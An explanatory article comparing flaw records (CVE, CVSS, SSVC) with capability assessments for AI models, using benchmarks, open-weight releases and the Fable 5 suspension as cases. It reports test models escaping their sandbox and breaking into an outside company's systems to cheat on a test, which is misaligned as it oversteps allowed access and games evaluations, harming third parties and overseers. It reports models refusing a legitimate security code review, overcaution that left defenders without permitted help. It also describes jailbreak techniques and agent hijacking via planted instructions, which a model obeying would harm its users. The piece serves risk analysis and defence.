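# Capability-Based Risk Assessment for AI Models

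## What a flaw record says and what a capability record says

Capability-based risk assessment means judging how dangerous an AI model is by what it could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or grow a pathogen. Software security has long relied instead on lists of flaws, which are specific defects that a person can describe, reproduce and, in principle, fix. AI developers and security researchers now record both capabilities and flaws for the same models. A model with many known flaws may be unable to hurt anyone, and one with none may still be able to do serious damage.

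### How software security records a flaw

The main public catalogue of software defects is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, which began in 1999. Each entry assigns an identifier to one defect. For example, CVE-2026-21852 is a data-leak defect in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists updating to version 2.0.65 as the fix. More than 530 organisations could issue these identifiers in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Many of them are software suppliers that number the defects in their own products. The list held 327,000 records in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

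The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) requires a record to name at least one product that the defect affects or may affect, and to give the defect's type or cause. The record should also list the versions that contain a fix. At a forum in July 2026, whose notes the CVE Program (2026) published, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) exists, but does not establish whether an organisation should deal with it before others.

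Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by the non-profit FIRST. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the defect, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack requires an account, and how badly it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVSS converts the answers into a number from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the calculation starts by assuming the worst about the current threat and the user's environment, and users can then correct both assumptions. A firm that keeps the affected server off the internet may therefore get a lower score than one that exposes it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also labels the scores. On the version 3 scale, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

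*Blueprint Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* notes that CVSS leaves users to work out what a score requires them to do. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. In the US government's version, set out in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, an analyst works through a decision tree with five inputs: whether attackers already exploit the vulnerability, its technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, how far the organisation's mission depends on the product, and the effect on public well-being. The tree ends in one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. "Track" means no action is necessary now and the fix can follow the standard update timeline, according to the definition reproduced in The CyberWire's *CISA releases Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorization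 (SSVC)*. "Act" means the organisation's leadership should get involved and the fix should happen as soon as possible.

These schemes rely on coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the supplier privately and keeps it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the supplier prepares a fix. They then agree on a date to publish the details together with the fix. The CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy, though its rules list the embargo as a usual component. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes about thirty years of this practice and adds that it protects researchers, who can cite it as proof of good faith if they face a legal dispute. The practice depends on a supplier who can make the fix, since a few weeks of secrecy are justified by the expectation that the defect will then be gone, or at least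 fixable.

### What a model can do, and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when someone makes a competent effort to elicit it. The definition includes effort because a model that fails at a task after one careless prompt may succeed with better instructions, more attempts or access to tools. A model can also have a capability that no user has yet used and that its developer never looked for.

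Most capabilities pose no threat. A dangerous capability is one that could materially help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether a skill does this depends on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment is very little help to a person without centrifuges or fissile material, but it may be more help to a state that already has the scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. The quantity of interest is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools and information they already have.

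A separate concept, propensity, is what a model tends to do unprompted or in ordinary use. CSIS makes a closely related distinction between a model obediently helping a criminal and a model breaking its rules while trying to be useful. A single event can involve both capability and propensity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had found a way out of their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models showed capability by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability and moving from system to system. They did so in order to cheat, though nobody had told them to attack an outside company, and that is evidence of propensity. A test that only checked whether they could break into a network would have missed it.

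A safeguard is anything a developer adds to a model or its service to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who may have an account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks simply reword a forbidden request. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also describes conversations that lead a model step by step towards an answer it would have refused at the start, and messages that hide the request in a code that the model can read but the filters cannot. A jailbreak only gives the user access to capabilities the model already has, which may be extensive or minimal.

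Safeguards are harder to design because many harmful skills are dual use, meaning they also have legitimate uses. The clearest examples are in computer security. CSIS reports that the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US defence research competition, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

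### Three cases

Suppose a shop's customer service chatbot answers a question about a delivery by giving the customer someone else's name, address and order. An engineer can reproduce the leak, trace it to the code that selects which customer's data enters the conversation, and fix that code. The leak is also easy to score with CVSS, because an attacker can reach the chatbot over the internet and the leak harms confidentiality but not integrity or availability. The underlying language model may have no dangerous capability. The leak can be scored and fixed without a CVE number, and it might not get one, since the chatbot is a hosted service that nobody else installs, and Cattell and Ghosh found that identifiers for such services existed but were rare.

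A model that finds unknown bugs in other people's software at a user's request is not malfunctioning. It is following its instructions, nobody has bypassed a safeguard, and there is no defect to repair. The capability may still be dangerous if an attacker uses it.

Such a model appears in the CVE list only indirectly, through records about other suppliers' products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* covers AI companies whose models may find vulnerabilities faster than the existing process can handle them. A participating company must have people validate each finding, supply reproducible evidence and tell the supplier before publication. If the supplier has no numbering authority of its own, the AI company may issue the identifier after 72 hours, unless someone else already has. Each resulting fix removes one bug from a supplier's product but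 does not reduce the model's ability to look for others.

The length of the list is also a poor measure of what models can do. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security looked for an effect of AI in the publication figures and told the July forum that he saw signs of recent growth. He also warned, according to the CVE Program, that findings become records only after human review and coordination. A sudden jump in capability could therefore show up late or as a backlog.

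The remaining case is a jailbreak. A developer has trained a model to refuse questions about toxic chemicals, but a user frames one as a scene in a play, and the model answers with a page of facts from an undergraduate textbook. This is a flaw because the developer intended a refusal. The user can repeat the trick, though more training may stop it, and it might also work on a more dangerous question. But the user learns nothing that a library would not have supplied, so the uplift is close to zero and the failure involves no dangerous capability. On a bare list of flaws, this jailbreak counts the same as one that drew working attack code out of a far more capable model.

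### Why most model behaviour falls outside the CVE definition

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as either a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules advise numbering authorities to count something only if it has a security impact, such as increasing an attacker's access or decreasing the target's availability. A model that finds bugs on request does neither to its owner's systems. The rules also exclude general-purpose malicious code, however much harm it does. By analogy, a tool that attackers use on other products is not itself a vulnerability, and a bug-finding model, which also has many honest uses, seems not to be one either.

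Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The rules advise against counting the bypass of "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Refusal training and content filters seem to be imperfect techniques of this kind. But a developer that forbids certain outputs has arguably set a policy, which a jailbreak violates. The rules let the numbering authority judge whether a policy about chemistry questions is a security policy, and advise an authority that cannot decide to issue the identifier.

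NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for leaving models out of the CVE system almost entirely. It compares a model to a database that returns private data because a careless website passed along an attacker's query. The database worked as intended, and the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a hostile prompt is likewise doing what it was trained to do, and that the application around it should have controlled access or caught the prompt. It makes one exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden trigger, because the damage is then in one identifiable file. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in where responsibility falls, and its summary of CVE policy mentions only the half of the definition about confidentiality, integrity and availability, which makes its conclusion easier to reach.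 Its practical point is still a good one, because a record stating that a certain model can leak training data or fall for hostile prompts would be true of practically every model and wouldn't help anyone find a fix.

Flaws in a model are also hard to count. The CVE Program advises authorities to count vulnerabilities separately if each can be fixed independently. That works for two errors in different parts of a program, but retraining a model may change its response to thousands of prompts at once, so it is unclear whether those thousands were one flaw or many. Cattell and Ghosh write that problems in machine-learning models are often probabilistic, with no sharp boundary between exploited and not exploited, and that the fix may be retraining, a new architecture or a new statement of what the model is for. Users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, and after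 a fix nobody can reproduce the problem.

The rules still allow AI entries. They forbid numbering authorities to decide a case solely on the type of technology, and give artificial intelligence as an example. At a workshop in 2024, participants worked through examples and saw no reason to deny identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). Agreement on which behaviours qualify has come more slowly. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) discussed a survey on AI-related vulnerabilities that gave mixed results. By October, the program's AI working group was drafting a guide. The group stressed that most issues arise in the applications of models and not in the models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). That same month, Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, still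 considered it unclear whether the list was ready to capture such vulnerabilities adequately.

### Fixing a defect, or deciding who should have the model

A flaw record is useful to people who can repair or update the flawed product. The supplier learns what to correct, and an administrator who reads the entry for Claude Code can check the installed version and replace it. The record no longer applies to anyone who has replaced the affected version.

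A capability record differs from a flaw record in both its readers and its contents. CSIS proposes that an evaluation specify the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model eases, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise. It should also specify which human and physical obstacles remain and whether the same capability helps defenders. None of these items is a defect that a software update could fix. A developer can use them to decide whether to sell a model to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, or keep it in-house. A government can compare them with capability thresholds, which are levels set in advance at which someone has promised to act.

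The embargo also works differently here, because no fix for the model's skill will arrive when it ends. The delay helps only if defenders use it to repair their own systems. CSIS therefore recommends structured access to highly capable cyber models, so that defenders have them before attackers do. This is possible only while the developer controls who can run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so it has to decide about access before publication.

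## The argument for scoring capabilities, premise by premise

The argument for recording what a model can do, and not only which prompts defeat its safeguards, has four premises:

1. Nobody can list all the flaws of a general-purpose model or close them permanently.
2. What a flaw is worth to an attacker depends on the capability behind it.
3. The capability outlasts each patch, and in an open-weight model it also survives the removal of the safeguards.
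4. Decisions about releasing a model, granting access to it and guarding it against theft concern the whole model, not one prompt.

A developer or government that accepts all four premises should want a record of model capabilities. Whether it should also stop keeping records of flaws depends on how well each premise withstands the strongest objection to it.

### Why the list of flaws is never complete

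A language model accepts almost any text, and its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, may hold a full library shelf. Nobody can test every prompt of that size. The difficulty is greater because the same words can serve different purposes. A request to show how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and a filter that checks only the request can't reliably distinguish them.

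Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses both illustrations and claims to have found a mathematical limit behind them. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. NIST wrote in its announcement that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. Similar claims had circulated for years. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed theorems about what AI systems cannot do and concluded that one family of them rules out any complete guarantee of security.

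The proof, in the preprint Vassilev (2025), assumes that an organisation has a policy, a finite set of rules that sorts text prompts into those it blocks and those it lets through. It also assumes a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. The theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement that it cannot verify, whatever proof it is given.

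The proof begins by showing that the set of blocked prompts is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to any blocked prompt gives a longer one that is just as unacceptable. For any whole number *n*, there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So the statement "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits" must be true for infinitely many blocked prompts *x*.

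Suppose the checker could verify this statement for at least one prompt. Someone could write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first pair the checker accepts, and prints that prompt. The program's length is fixed except for the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down, or 20 bits when *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore far shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly no program that short can print. This contradiction means that the checker never accepts a proof of any of these statements, although infinitely many are true. Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's result in 1974, and Vassilev applies it to blocked prompts.

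Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not establish this. The unverifiable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the model would answer it. The policy also already blocks the prompts in question. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt meets all of the theorem's assumptions, so the proof applies to it, yet no prompt evades it. Such a filter would be useless. The hard part of designing a safeguard is blocking the harmful requests while still answering the others, and the theorem contains no measure of usefulness.

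A second version of the theorem covers real models, whose context windows are finite. These models can receive only finitely many prompts, so if people could agree on which ones were unacceptable, a complete list would exist in principle. In practice nobody could compile it, because, as Vassilev notes, there are not enough resources on Earth to go through every string that fits in a modern context window. This practical limit is a better reason to believe the premise than the theorem is. Neither version indicates the failure rate, how long an attacker would have to search, or how much harm the resulting answer could do.

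Experience also supports the premise. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents (models that act through software tools) succeeded almost every time. A more recent government test had more mixed results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried took control of the model. But this perfect score was a poor guide to how the model would fare against new attacks. When an automated system kept devising them, GLM-5.2 held out for fewer rounds than the closed US models in the comparison.

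An incomplete list is still useful, though. Administrators keep installing patches even though the CVE list keeps growing. Vassilev takes the same view of AI. He points out that his proof doesn't give attackers a method of attack, and that a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. He recommends that developers search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update their safeguards against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is to make finding the next exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

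That is an argument for keeping flaw records, and it comes from the person who proved the theorem that people might cite against them. The premise survives only in a weaker form, which is that the list, however long, contains no information about how much harm the next unlisted prompt could do.

### What a jailbreak is worth

A jailbreak adds no skill, so its value to an attacker depends on the model. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 measured part of this directly. Its staff wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose and gave them to each model. They then repeated the requests using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. They graded each answer on whether the model complied and on how many of the specific terms expected in a useful answer it included.

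GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's answers. A jailbreak can evidently get a reply and still leave the attacker with less than a plain request would have, which a count of successful jailbreaks would not show. The grading has limits too, since an answer can contain all the right terms and be wrong.

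CAISI also found the opposite case, in which an attacker needs no jailbreak. It gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability), and the model never refused. How much this matters depends almost entirely on how good the model is at developing exploits.

The tasks came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points at 16 stages, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI measured capability with the full set and a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles whose solution reveals a hidden string.

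| Model | ExploitBench, share of points | Capture-the-flag, share solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

For these runs, CAISI used versions of the three US models without their usual external filters to see what the models could do at their best. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview earned well over twice as many points as GLM-5.2. If both models failed to refuse the same request, an attacker would therefore get much more help from Mythos Preview. The ranking depends on the task, since GPT-5.5 came out ahead on the puzzles.

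The premise fails for attacks in which the model's user is the victim. In agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out as if its user had asked. CAISI tested this with emails, calendar events and documents. The attacker can then use whatever the agent can reach, such as a mailbox or a payment account. An attacker therefore gains more from hijacking a mediocre model with access to a company's email than a brilliant model that has no access to anything. CVSS, which already scores access and damage, suits these flaws reasonably well.

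Some outputs are also harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an example. A jailbreak that produces it is serious even if the model could not help anyone break into a computer or make a weapon. The premise is therefore true only of flaws that let malicious people use the model's skills, which is a narrower class than its wording suggests.

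### What remains after a patch

Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak that gets exploit code out of its model, and trains the model to refuse that kind of request. The model can still write exploits, and another prompt may get it to do so. Customers with permission to test their own systems will also continue to use the skill. The developer usually wants to keep it, because finding and exploiting bugs is dual use and defenders pay for it.

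A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can add filters and close accounts, but it gives up most of this control when it publishes the weights. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the developer cannot then apply monitoring, filtering and bans to everyone who runs the model. The published weights still include the effects of refusal training, but anyone who has them can try to undo it. CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, and treated its prompting results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

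Anthropic tested this on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals and found that it could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open ones. The two government institutes don't sell access to models, and they give similar warnings about open weights.

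The remaining skills are considerable. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In another test, Anthropic gave a smaller version of the model public information about two known vulnerabilities, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. It combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Releasing a better-behaved version later would not remove these skills from the copies people already have.

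### Equal capability and unequal refusals

Two models with the same skills pose different risks if one refuses to help attackers and the other does not, but they would get the same rating if only their capabilities were recorded. This is the best objection to the idea that lasting capability is what matters, and tests of GLM-5.2 provide the evidence for it.

The safety non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, citing TechCrunch's report of the findings, says GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set.

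CAISI's results are less stark, since GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests. CAISI concluded that the safeguards respond mainly to malicious wording, and that the model helps with offensive work when the request has none. This may explain SaferAI's refusal rate of zero, if its tasks were phrased neutrally. On sensitive biology questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones.

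It is harder to say whether the models were equally capable. CAISI combined the results of several cyber benchmarks and placed GLM-5.2 close to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the AI security company Irregular compared the models by type of task. It found that GLM-5.2 showed similar technical depth on self-contained problems but solved none of the challenges that require a long series of dependent steps, where Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. GLM-5.2 was therefore a weaker attacker than its combined score implies, which partly offsets its greater willingness to help.

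GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are closer in capability, at least on ExploitBench, where they succeeded about 12% and 14% of the time. They differ mainly in access. Anthropic restricts who may use Mythos, while anyone with suitable hardware can run GLM-5.3. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, and refused nothing. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. An attacker without access to the strongest closed models may still get more from GLM-5.3 because they can run it.

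These comparisons show that any account of risk should include safeguards and access, but not that capability is unimportant. An open-weight model's refusals protect against people who run it as supplied, which may be most people, including many who would misuse it on impulse. They don't stop someone willing to alter the model, who can then share the altered copy with everyone else. Refusals are more effective in a hosted model, because users cannot alter it and the developer can watch for repeated attempts.

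More refusals are not always better, either. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, written by developers of the open-source project OpenWorker, describes their attempt to have AI models review the project's code for security problems. Claude Fable 5 refused, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused after mapping out possible attacks. The developers then completed the review with two open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. This is one anecdote from people who favour open models, but the more cautious models left a defender worse off, and a score that simply rewarded refusals would have rated them higher for it.

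### Decisions about a whole model

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls. The company may well have fixed individual flaws during the delay, but it still had to decide whether to release all of the model's capabilities together, in a single file of weights.

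The same holds for securing a model's weights. Someone who stole a closed model would have it without the hosted service's filters and account checks. To decide how much protection the weights deserve, the security team would need to know what a thief could do with them, and a list of prompts that got past the filters would help them very little with that.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains one such decision. Reflection, which develops open-weight models, found that Beam was better at offensive cyber tasks than every other Western open model, but not as good as the leading open models overall. It rated the danger as "Limited" under its own framework, reasoning that Beam had no decisive or novel capability that would shift the balance between attackers and defenders, that it gave attackers little beyond their existing tools, and that defenders would benefit from an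 open release.

None of those reasons refers to a particular jailbreak, though Reflection also ran jailbreak tests on Beam. Reflection was judging its own product, and its reasoning has a weakness. If each developer compares its model with the best open models already available, every release can look like a small step, but together the releases may add up to a large increase in what attackers can do.

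Individual flaws also sometimes lead to decisions about whole models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two models for every user, citing a reported jailbreak and wider security concerns, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Even then, the flaw may matter because of what the model might do once the jailbreak succeeds.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more basic objection that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by looking at a model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use it. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is on the linked page, which the model never processes, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from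 writing emails at all.

They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They also argue that information on how to create pathogens was already on the internet in 2024, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the cells and spreading the pathogen. On disinformation, they note that true statements can mislead people more effectively than lies. A model that refused to write anything false could still write accurate summaries for someone who then added misleading context.

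They conclude from this that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's activity after the fact, and judging intent from hundreds of queries is far easier than judging it from a single request. In their view, a developer considering whether to publish a model's weights should ask how much risk the release would add to the risk from existing models and other technology.

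Using that approach, they and their collaborators concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in creating sexual images of people without their consent. The method is sound, but the first conclusion is out of date because open models can now build complete browser exploits. A developer of one of those models has since delayed publication on security grounds.

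*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects to ruling out either approach in advance. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the conditions of use, and that choosing well takes skill and careful thought. This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't explain how to choose.

The essay leaves more room for capability records than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people can misuse any model, so they see little point in using red teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) to find out whether misuse is possible. They want testers to find out instead what the best models enable attackers to do, so that defenders have some warning. For instance, testers could check whether a model can automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to covering its tracks. Such testing is a capability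 assessment, and their objection applies to treating its result as a safety rating, which would leave out who has access, what they intend and which defences they face.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want third parties to lead the testing, because developers have a reason not to look very hard. If a developer finds a harmful answer, it can train the model not to give it and avoid bad publicity. But if it builds the best attack tools it can, it might discover that its model is useful to hackers and that it has no way to prevent this. It would then have to admit to releasing the model knowingly.

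### What flaw reports do better

A developer can act on a flaw report directly and rerun the same prompt to check whether a fix worked, but has no comparable next step after seeing a high score on ExploitBench. The score also doesn't show whether the safeguards on the public version work, particularly if the tester had them switched off.

Outsiders can produce flaw reports without much help from the developer. Anyone with an account may come across a prompt that defeats a safeguard the developer has advertised, and can show the evidence to others. CAISI, however, needed versions of the US models without their usual filters to measure them at full strength, and the public doesn't have these versions. Flaw reporting is therefore one of the few checks that a developer can't prevent by withholding special access, although it can still close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

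A report about one company's model can protect another company's customers. Vassilev told NIST that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems that share it. Public collections of flaws also make comparisons possible. CAISI's safeguard tests used 30 public jailbreaks, and its hijacking tests used 31 public attacks. Without these, CAISI would have had only its own attacks, and outsiders would find the results harder to check.

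For these reasons, Cattell and Ghosh propose extending coordinated disclosure from software vulnerabilities to AI flaws, including those, such as bias, that are not security problems. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) call for standardised flaw reports, legal protection for the researchers who submit them, and a shared system for sending each report to every company it may affect. They consider this urgent partly because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

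Current practice falls well short of this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as sellers of AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. About 40% paid for valid reports, and another 16% accepted them without payment. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that supply the underlying models did better than the rest. About half of them mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms.

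Even companies that invite reports about AI often exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that 90% of the relevant policies accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, and 71% accepted prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. Only 27% accepted jailbreaks, and 17% accepted false statements by the model. Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resembled ordinary security defects. These percentages must refer to a small group, since only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI.

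More encouragingly, about 67% of the policies that mentioned AI promised some legal protection to researchers acting in good faith, compared with 18% of those that did not mention AI. But a policy is useful only if somebody acts on the reports. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier research team that told several suppliers of commercial language software about a weakness their products shared. The team received little response, and most of the suppliers had not fixed the problem at the time.

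The study also compared the policies with 1,130 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or inappropriate content, while companies and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Many reporting programmes therefore leave out the kind of failure that people outside the companies most often record. This is a fault in how companies set up their programmes, and it doesn't suggest that a wider programme would fail. But it means that much of the case for AI flaw reporting rests on the record of flaw reporting in software security and on what better programmes could achieve.

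### Adding capability records to flaw records

The four premises support keeping capability records alongside flaw records, but not replacing flaw records with them. Replacement would make sense only if knowing a model's capabilities made it useless to know where its safeguards fail, which is clearly false for a hosted model. As long as the developer controls access, each jailbreak it blocks makes misuse a little harder, and a developer that stopped collecting reports would learn of the next jailbreak only when an attacker used it.

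The case for replacement is strongest for failed refusals in open-weight models. If anyone can remove the refusals, one more prompt that gets past them adds little to what a determined attacker could already do, and a government deciding how to respond would learn more from a good measure of capability. Casual misuse is still some reason to record these failures.

Hijacking flaws still matter in an open-weight model, because the person running it is the potential victim and wants to keep the protection. A company that uses GLM-5.2 to sort its email needs to know about a new hijacking attack as much as it would with a closed model, and the model's ExploitBench score would not help the company decide what to do.

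## Rating a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks

Deciding how much a jailbreak matters requires combining a record of the flaw with a record of what the model can do. The US government faced that decision in June 2026 over a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, without an agreed method for making it. Within weeks, Anthropic and several other companies had drafted a rating scale. Its central measure is how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools already allow, and the hardest objections to the scale concern that measure.

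### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. At worst, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give any customer the capabilities Anthropic reserved for those partners.

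On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

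Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined a White House request to patch or withdraw Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. According to CNAS, the administration called the company behind the report a "highly credible trusted partner".

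Anthropic's side told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. By this account, officials told the company at 1 p.m. on the Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Anthropic said publicly that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works on a few requests but not across many kinds. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on what Anthropic knew, because a company can't patch a jailbreak that nobody has described to it.

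Anthropic later reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same work to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask and that the government's response was far out of proportion.

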